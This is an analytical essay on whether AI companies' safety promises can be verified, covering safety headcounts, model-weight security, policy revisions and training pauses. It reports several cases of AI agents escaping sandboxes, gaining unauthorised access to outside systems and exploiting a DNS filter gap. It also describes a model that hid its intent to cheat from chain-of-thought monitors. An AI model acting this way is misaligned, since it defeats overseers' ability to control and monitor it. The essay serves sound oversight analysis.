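The broadest recent figures come from a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which gives "a rough estimate" of staffing at the leading companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Neither the method nor the definition of a safety job is disclosed.

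The definition of safety staff could easily change the result. If Olson had left out 400 people who dealt with fraud and abuse at the four companies, including them would double the share to 7%. A count of full-time staff also ignores people who do safety research for part of the week. OpenAI started a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers in April 2026, and a company could choose whether to include such fellows in its headcount.

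An average over four companies also hides large differences. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those numbers come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. The definition hardly matters for xAI, because two or three people seem too few to be "sufficient resources" for carrying out a safety framework at a company that trains frontier models, unless many other employees share the work.

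Kokotajlo's 16 were people who worked on the long-term risks of AGI, while the 200 at OpenAI probably include many who work on current models. OpenAI may well have hired more safety researchers in the 19 months between the two figures, but the twelvefold difference doesn't measure how many.

Companies could publish how many safety staff they have and how they define the term. So far they have shown little interest, and the three measures that Anthropic proposed in September 2026 for tracking AI development do not include the number of safety staff.

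### Whether closing a team breaks a promise

Closing the Superalignment team does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its word about staff, although critics often treat it as proof of a broken promise. OpenAI promised to assemble a team, and it did. In the announcement, it also said it expected other teams to contribute, and it did not promise to keep this one for any length of time. If the same researchers had continued the same experiments under new managers, closing the team would have changed little except who they reported to.

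The staff departures are much better evidence. OpenAI had presented a four-year effort under two named leaders, but within 14 months both leaders and Schulman had left, along with nearly half of the staff by Kokotajlo's count. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Some researchers continued similar work elsewhere in the company, so OpenAI did not abandon the subject. But it very likely failed to sustain the concentrated effort it had announced, even if it did what it literally said it would do about staff.

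The same inference is weaker for Preparedness. A company can test its models for dangerous abilities without a team of that name. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold. TNW treats this as a sign that some part of the company could still stop a release, though OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The slowdown could also have resulted from work the team did before July.

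OpenAI usually replies to such criticism that safety work belongs throughout the company. Greg Brockman, its president, said that the 2026 changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Google and Meta have also dispersed safety or responsibility teams, and Axios reported in 2024 that they too defended this as better than keeping the work in a separate team. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the same argument when OpenAI merged Superalignment into its research division.

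The argument for placing safety staff within the teams that build models has some merit. A central team can write warnings that nobody acts on, and the engineers who build a model may know more about its weaknesses than assessors in another department. Critics answer that a separate team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. They also doubt that safety staff who report to the head of research have as much power to delay a product as a separate team would.

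Which side is right may depend on the kind of safety work. A chatbot's managers have reason to want a fraud filter, since customers and regulators will complain if it fails. They have much less reason to let a researcher spend a year on how to control systems that don't exist yet. Spreading safety staff across product teams therefore seems riskier for the kind of research Superalignment did than for product safety.

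Safety work is also harder to find when no named team does it. When The New Yorker asked to speak with OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. The remark is poor evidence about what OpenAI's researchers do, but the representative would have known whom to contact if there had been a named team.

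To settle the argument about a particular reorganisation, an outsider would need to know what each person affected worked on six months before and six months after the change, for how many hours a week, and whether they kept their access to unreleased models and to compute. The outsider would also need to know how often safety staff had asked to delay a release, how often the company agreed, and who could overrule them. The case for integration would look good if most of the researchers kept their projects and the company still delayed releases at their request, but it would look weak if most of them now tuned products, even if they had safety titles.

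Companies have most of this information, and employees could confirm much of it. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the rules for the outside assessors the company admitted in November 2026 provide for discussions with employees. But the programme is meant to evaluate the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring, not staffing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

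## Promises to protect model weights

A company cannot undo the theft of its model weights. Once a thief has a copy, the company cannot switch it off, correct its faults or find out what the thief is doing with it. By contrast, a company that gives its safety researchers too little compute one year can give them more the next.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights rather than other secrets such as training data, partly because weights combine nearly everything that makes a model expensive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, but running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights, a thief would need chips and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), but might be able to infer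 the architecture from the weights.

The company's filters, which can block a request for help with a bioweapon, run on the servers that customers use to reach the model, so a thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids them. The thief can also train the model further until it stops refusing such requests. A foreign government might be more interested in using the model for hacking or for its own AI research. Models whose weights a company publishes don't need protection from theft, since anyone can download them.

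### Who might take the weights

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them. The methods range from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and include bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired and tampering with a supplier's equipment. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

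RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and drew on their estimates of how feasible each method was for different attackers. The experts agreed more about what amateurs and criminals could do than about what states could do. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for state-scale operations. The experts also generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Even an unwitting insider can be a risk, because a hacker who takes over a researcher's account can do whatever the researcher can.

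Protecting model weights mostly means giving few people and machines access to them and monitoring that access closely. The size of the weights helps the defender. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the company lets no more than 10 megabytes a second leave its data centre, copying the model out takes more than two days, even if the thief uses the whole allowance. That gives the company some time to notice. Most staff can also do their jobs through a restricted interface that runs the model without letting them copy it.

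Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its safety framework, and the entry for October 2024 lists the security controls it planned. An employee would need a colleague's approval, a stated reason and a physical security key to get temporary access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices. It described these plans as non-binding.

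Such controls slow research. A researcher who must wait for a colleague to inspect every command will run fewer experiments, so a company in a hurry has a reason to relax the rules, and outsiders would not see the change. Even basic precautions are not universal. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

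### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system should withstand. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
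| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets cover a single operation and exclude tools the attacker already has. States reuse such tools, so an attack that would cost a newcomer millions may cost a state far less.

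The levels let a company state its promise precisely, but they do not make the promise easier to check. Each level is a claim that the company could withstand certain attacks, which may never have happened. Outsiders cannot tell a company at level 2 from one at level 4 until someone attacks them, and perhaps not even then.

Companies have mostly used the levels to say what security future models will need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to create new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if other companies do not. For the weapons case, it promises protections at least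 as strong as its current ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which follow Anthropic's own standard and do not correspond exactly to a RAND level.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended security level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These levels describe the security a model would require, so an outsider cannot infer from them what Google has in place.

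RAND called Level 5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements.

### What companies have published

Companies can at least describe their protections in public. Wang and colleagues checked whether the 16 signatories of the White House commitments had done so. Three of their 30 yes-or-no indicators covered the promise on weights: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two of the researchers scored every company separately, agreed about three quarters of the time, and settled their disagreements with their colleagues. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports.

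Across all 30 indicators, the companies averaged 54%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic mentioned an insider programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

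(The paper also gives the average for weight security as 22.9% in one place, which must be a slip. Only five companies scored above zero and none met all three indicators, so together they met at most 10 of a possible 48, or 20.8%.)

The scores measure what companies disclose about their security, not how well they protect their model weights. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, while a company can score 67% by describing two controls that its staff routinely bypass.

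Some of the zeros are even less informative. Wang and colleagues doubt that the promise suits companies that mostly don't develop models. Meta and Stability AI had published the weights of their best-known models, so they had less to protect, though the promise still covered their unreleased models.

At least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that companies can disclose this much without endangering their weights. If Anthropic can say that it has an insider programme, Google and Microsoft could probably say whether they have one too.

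### What silence proves

A company that reports no thefts may have good security, may have missed a theft, or may be hiding one. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The leaks that outsiders know about are unrepresentative. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. People found out about both leaks because the weights appeared online, but a spy agency would not publish weights it had stolen.

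A public theft is therefore much stronger evidence than a year without one. In the earlier example of a careful company with a 2% yearly risk of theft and a careless one with a 10% risk, suppose that only a quarter of thefts become public. After a public theft, an observer who started out undecided should be 83% confident that the company is careless. After a year without a public theft, they should be only 50.5% confident that it is careful, and after ten such years they should be about 55% confident.

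OpenAI has already kept one intrusion from the public. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

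OpenAI signed the White House commitments, including the one on weight security, three months after that staff meeting. The public did not yet know about the intrusion. The intrusion did not break the promise, since it came earlier and apparently did not involve weights. But it shows that a frontier AI company can suffer a serious breach, decide that outsiders don't need to know, and keep it out of the news for more than a year. Keeping quiet may be reasonable when a hacker has taken only informal technical talk. But the company made that judgment alone, and a company that had lost its weights could also decide to keep quiet, for worse reasons.

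The kind of information the hacker took may be harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, which are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A company could therefore fully keep its promise about weights and still lose much of what a rival would need to build a similar model.

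The security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 reveal little about how well it guards its model weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after someone had misconfigured an outside evaluation environment. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case in August, when Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In these cases a model got into other people's systems, and none of the reports describes anyone stealing Anthropic's weights.

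Another disclosure from that summer is more relevant, although it also concerned a different safeguard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen what users ask and what models answer. A company can sincerely believe that a protection is working when it isn't, so even an honest statement that no theft has occurred is only as reliable as the company's ability to detect one.

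### Keeping a promise by changing it

A company can limit which thieves its promise covers, so even a proven theft would not always show that the promise was broken. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists these limits unusually clearly. Its ASL-3 security standard is supposed to make the company "highly protected" against criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees and state programmes that attack broadly without singling out a target. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. If Chinese or Russian intelligence stole the weights in an operation aimed at Anthropic, the company could truthfully say it had met its standard.

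Version 2.2 also narrowed the list by excluding more insiders. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly capable employees working under a foreign government's influence. The new version excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill.

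Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 have lasting access to systems that process weights and 350 can request it. Under the new definition, the standard covers theft by the other 600, who would have to break in first, but not by the 400 who could most easily steal the weights. Anthropic did not publish the real numbers or explain what counts as such a system, so outsiders could not tell how large the change was.

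Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and gave reasons for each kind of danger that triggers the standard. The first danger was that a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this threat depends on many people getting hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. It therefore argued that the few employees capable of theft would not change the risk much. The second danger was a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic was mainly worried that such a model might itself sabotage the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

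Critics found both arguments too narrow. Someone might steal a model for commercial reasons, and copies could then spread to people who want weapons. A less careful company or a hostile government could also use a stolen model that can do a researcher's work to speed up its own AI development. Critics also pointed out that outside criminals often hijack an insider's account. Controls that stop a hijacked account would mostly stop its owner too, so a company that does not guard against insiders may also struggle to keep out the criminals it has promised to stop.

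Anthropic's first argument has some force, since a jailbreak can spread to thousands of people in a day. The second seems much weaker, because it covers only what the model might do at Anthropic, not what a thief might do with it. It is also strange to call the change "minor" when the standard no longer covers the people with the easiest route to the weights.

Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard, as described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its framework required ASL-3 security, or equally strong temporary measures, as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed them. The timing also led critics to wonder whether Anthropic's protections met the new wording but not the old, which might have put the company in breach before the revision. Anthropic might instead have had adequate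 temporary measures, or have reached its decision about Opus 4 only after the change, and no public information shows which explanation is correct.

The word "insider" caused another dispute later in 2025. Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to cloud companies, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights are only as secure as those companies make them. Some of the companies also develop AI, and the ASL-3 standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams, so the post concludes that Anthropic was probably in violation. After exchanges with people at Anthropic, its author guessed that the company counts the cloud companies' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, who fall outside the promise. He considered this an extreme stretch of the word, though "not wholly inconsistent". It would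 be hard to audit a promise that informed readers can interpret so differently.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Version 2.2 had required at least protection against theft by states before the company could train or deploy a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now recommends that level of protection for the whole industry but does not promise to follow the recommendation on its own.

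In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) argued that some of the stronger protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and quoted RAND's judgment that level 5 was not currently possible. RAND's judgment only partly supports Anthropic's case, because the protection Anthropic now recommends is roughly level 4. In the new framework, Anthropic also argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

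The industry recommendations are stricter in one way than anything Anthropic had promised. For models that can automate AI research, they call for protection even against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic evidently agrees that such insiders are a concern at that stage, but it has included protection against them only as an aspiration.

Anthropic instead promises things that are easier to achieve. One early goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security, and by April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Launching a project does not necessarily make a company's weights any safer. Still, a modest promise that a company expects to keep has some advantage over an ambitious one that it expects to rewrite. Anthropic also publishes old versions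 of its framework and a log of the changes, which let critics spot the narrowing in 2025. A company that kept its standards private could have made the same change without anyone noticing.

### Checking security without helping attackers

Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, such as which employees can approve access to the weights or which alarms are slow, because disclosing them could help attackers. But a company with something to hide can give the same reason, so that reason cannot justify silence about everything.

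Much of what outsiders want to know would help a thief very little. A company could publish the RAND security level it believes it has reached, roughly how many people can get access to the weights, when outsiders last tested its defences, and how many employees work on security. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work in security or "security-adjacent" roles, although a company could easily relabel other jobs as "security-adjacent".

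A company can have secret details checked by letting in someone who reports only a conclusion. This is most commonly done through certification, in which an auditor compares the company's controls with a general standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 and customers receive a report or certificate. An audit can establish that the controls exist and, for some kinds of audit, that they worked in the cases the auditor sampled over several months, but not that a determined attacker would fail. The company also chooses which systems the audit covers, and may leave out the research cluster where the newest weights are. Anthropic lists SOC 2 compliance under ASL-2, its lower standard, which is meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, and this suggests that the certificate proves little about protection against organised criminals or states.

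More specific assessments are more informative. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro cloud system so that none of its own staff can reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. This is good evidence that a curious engineer at the cloud company could not copy a model, but weaker evidence of protection against a skilled team with unlimited physical access to the machines. The assessment does not cover how an AI company's own employees handle the weights.

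A penetration test, in which a company hires experts to attack its systems, comes closest to testing the promise itself. If the testers find no weakness, that is much stronger evidence of security than a year without a reported breach. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that a company has a weakness a criminal gang could exploit, and that good testers would find such a weakness 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the observer should lower the estimate to about 55%, a substantial drop that still leaves the company more likely than not to be vulnerable.

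The result also goes out of date, because engineers change the systems every week. The public benefits only if it learns what the testers were allowed to try. A team that may not bribe staff, enter the building or attack suppliers has not tested several of RAND's categories of attack. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard calls for regular attacks by well-known experts and a sample-based audit of its controls, but requires the company to share the findings only with its own management. Publishing the testers' names, the date, the rules of the test and whether the testers reached the weights would tell outsiders a good deal while revealing very little to attackers.

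Neither auditors nor hired testers can fully imitate a hostile state. Intelligence agencies know of attacks that have never become public, so a government review is probably the only credible way to check a company's claim to have reached level 4 or 5. An agency could also tell a company about a theft it had missed. But the public would have to take the agency's word, and the agency may not be neutral if its government buys the company's models or wants the company to stay ahead of foreign rivals. RAND adds that weights will be much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such attacks on their own soil. A reviewing agency in one of those countries might itself be among the most likely to steal the weights.

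## Promises not to pursue a line of research

A company may promise never to pursue a line of research, or to hold off until it meets some condition, as with a pause in training. Either way, it can prove that it kept the promise only by giving a full account of its work.

Auditors usually work from samples, which are a poor way to check a promise not to pursue a line of research. Suppose a company runs 10,000 experiments a year and an auditor picks 500 at random. If the company promised that a fifth of its experiments would be about safety, the auditor's estimate will usually be within 4 percentage points of the true share. But if the company promised never to run a certain kind of experiment and ran three, the auditor has only about a one-in-seven chance of picking any of them. For a 90% chance, the auditor would have to examine more than half of the experiments.

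Even an auditor who finds the right experiment may be unable to say whether it was forbidden. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes a demonstration, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine AI agents carried out a safety research project by themselves. The agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for a week. If a company had promised both to do safety research and not to automate AI research, it could cite this project as proof of good faith, and a critic could cite it as a breach. The computing cost roughly $18,000, far too little for an outsider to notice in a company's electricity use or chip orders.

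### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. By the end of the month, Altman had said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In Axios' account, Altman did not say which training had stopped or for how long.

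OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August. It described, in the past tense, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on "our latest models intended for deployment", but gave no start or end date. The wording does not cover the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, or any model OpenAI did not intend to release. Smaller training runs continued, partly to gather evidence that the largest planned run, which was still on hold, would be safe.

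Immediately after the breach, OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the other jobs one by one. Altman's remark in July could refer to this stoppage, the two-week pause or both.

During those two weeks, an outsider would have seen nothing unusual. ChatGPT kept working, and OpenAI could use the chips from the paused runs for other jobs, so even a cloud provider watching the total load might not have noticed the pause. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but outsiders can't detect a delay unless they know the original schedule.

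OpenAI was more open about its next pause. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

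OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September, while it was in force. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). In November it gave the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

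Public accounts still differ on how long the full pause lasted. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted by IANS, the company stopped one run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. Condon dates that decision to 25 September. If that date is right, the full pause lasted about six days, and the eleven days in OpenAI's later account include a period when only one run had stopped. But Condon may have mistaken the announcement for the decision. OpenAI could settle the question from its logs, which outsiders don't have.

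The scope of the pause is also uncertain. OpenAI had paused all tool use by its most capable models until it had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But OpenAI wrote in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, that it had "used our strongest models to red-team the boundaries" of its new training environment. A model can hardly attack a network without tools. Either the pause had an exception for red-teaming, which would be sensible, the testing happened after 1 October, or OpenAI used different models.

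OpenAI very likely paused much of its frontier training in September. To announce the pause, it had to admit that an agent had got around its controls, and many employees would have known if the training had continued. But outsiders have to infer the pause from the company's motives, and they cannot tell much from those about how complete it was.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it had met its condition for resuming. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This rule is easier to check than a bare promise to hold back, because an assessor with a full list of runs could ask for the document behind each one. The most rigorous version of such documents is the "safety case" used in industries such as aviation. OpenAI called this an "aspirational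 north star", so it was not promising to have one before it resumed training three days later.

Whether a company says it has paused can depend on what it counts as a pause. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down. But 北京商报 later reported that, after its models had got into outside systems during tests, Anthropic froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. If the report is accurate, Anthropic may have done some of what OpenAI called a pause without using the word.

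### What Anthropic said about the frontier

People have argued for years over whether Anthropic promised not to push AI capabilities forward. In the clearest early text, *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it generally did not publish its capability research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This explains a publishing policy but does not rule out doing the research or selling a model that benefits from it.

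The same document describes how Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to hold it back for safety research before releasing it to the public in March 2023. For most of that time, an outsider could not have told whether a company was holding back a strong chatbot or didn't have one.

The dispute began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and reported that its largest version beat GPT-4 on many standard tests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had reportedly understood from Amodei that the company would not launch a model that meaningfully advanced the frontier. Some others in the AI safety community remembered hearing similar assurances. Anthropic's defenders replied that no public document contained such a commitment.

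A promise about launches would be one of the easier promises not to do something to check, since anyone can test a released model against its rivals. People would still argue over "meaningfully", because GPT-4 was a year old by then and the gap was small. But outsiders couldn't even establish what the promise was. If Amodei made it in conversation, Anthropic could drop it without removing anything from its website. If he said something more cautious and listeners remembered it as a promise, the company has no record it can use to correct them.

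Anthropic no longer claims to stay behind, whatever it said in private. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices if it is in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that at other times it doesn't. Outsiders can't work out how often each happens, because they mostly hear about the sacrifices the company chooses to describe.

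### Promises that companies withdrew in public

Anthropic made its best-known abstention promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. No pause under this commitment is publicly known. Anthropic may have had the required protections ready every time, or it may have interpreted the requirements leniently, as critics suspected when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. It could also have paused briefly without disclosing it. The public record would look much the same in each case.

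Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the automatic pause. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first. Press reports described the remaining commitment as a promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

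The new conditions are harder to check than the old one, and Anthropic itself can't be sure about one of them, whether it is ahead of its rivals. It knows how good its own unreleased models are but can only guess at its rivals'. If Anthropic's best released model is three months ahead of a rival's, but the rival has an unreleased model better than anything Anthropic has, Anthropic could believe in good faith that it is ahead and be wrong. It could also be ahead but doubt it, and carry on when it should have delayed.

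Still, everybody could see the change, because Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy online alongside the new one.

Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance shows the same contrast over a longer period. In June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the US military. The list included weapons, which Google defined by their "principal purpose or implementation", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its AI principles with a version that had no such list. Journalists reported the removal the same day, since they only had to compare the page with an archived copy.

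In the seven years before Google deleted the pledge, nobody outside the company could say with confidence whether it was keeping it. The sharpest argument was over Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees who protested feared that the military would use it, while Google said that the contract was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. The words "principal purpose" in the pledge made the argument almost impossible to settle, because a general cloud service has thousands of uses and no single main one. The deletion showed that Google no longer wanted to be bound by the pledge, but not whether it had kept it until then.

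A company that openly withdraws a promise gets bad headlines at once, while one that quietly breaks the same promise may never get any. Critics who treat every withdrawal as a betrayal make the quiet breach more attractive. A withdrawal is a bad sign about what the company will do next, but withdrawing a promise publicly is at least more honest than leaving it published and ignoring it.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

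Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Safety researchers want companies not to reward or punish a model for this reasoning, because monitoring systems check it for signs of bad intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote that it was going to. When they penalised it for thoughts about cheating, it stopped writing them down but continued to cheat.

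OpenAI has come close to making such a promise. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). His statement describes an aim and leaves room for exceptions.

OpenAI's other plans make the line hard to locate. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was improving its reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, to "better detect and discourage unsafe behavior". If the reward models base their scores only on the AI's actions, this is ordinary safety training, but if they also use its chain of thought, it is what Baker and colleagues warned against. In an intermediate case, engineers might use the chain of thought to find a problem, then change the training until the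 problem is no longer visible, without ever formally penalising a thought.

An outsider who could read all of a model's reasoning would still have trouble spotting a breach, because a well-behaved model and one its developer had trained to look well-behaved would both produce reasoning with no signs of misbehavior. Most broken promises leave some evidence, but breaking this one removes the evidence that would have shown something was wrong.

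The company itself may not know whether it is keeping such a promise. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had given its reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models. If Anthropic had promised never to train on the reasoning, it would have broken that promise by accident, and its managers could have sincerely told the public they were keeping it.

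### Cryptography, where secrecy is the point

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

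Earlier that month, The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

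Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies refused the request, are still negotiating, or agreed and said nothing. If they did agree, they made the promise to the agency, which could ask for records that the public will never see.

Companies have good reason to keep the details of these promises secret. Naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look. Most evidence that the research had stopped would do the same, since a list of cancelled experiments shows which approaches were promising. The more dangerous the research is, the less a company can safely publish to prove that it has stopped.

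It is also unclear what a pause would cover. The companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. A company could close its cryptography project and still accidentally find another weakness while measuring a new model's mathematical ability. To rule that out, it would have to stop testing many mathematical skills, which would also make it harder to tell whether the model is dangerous.

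Outsiders can check a few related things. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record. Both companies also promised to switch to newer cryptographic standards by mid-2027, and anyone with the right software will be able to check much of that switch by connecting to the companies' public servers.

### Calls for restraint

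In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet or promise to slow down themselves.

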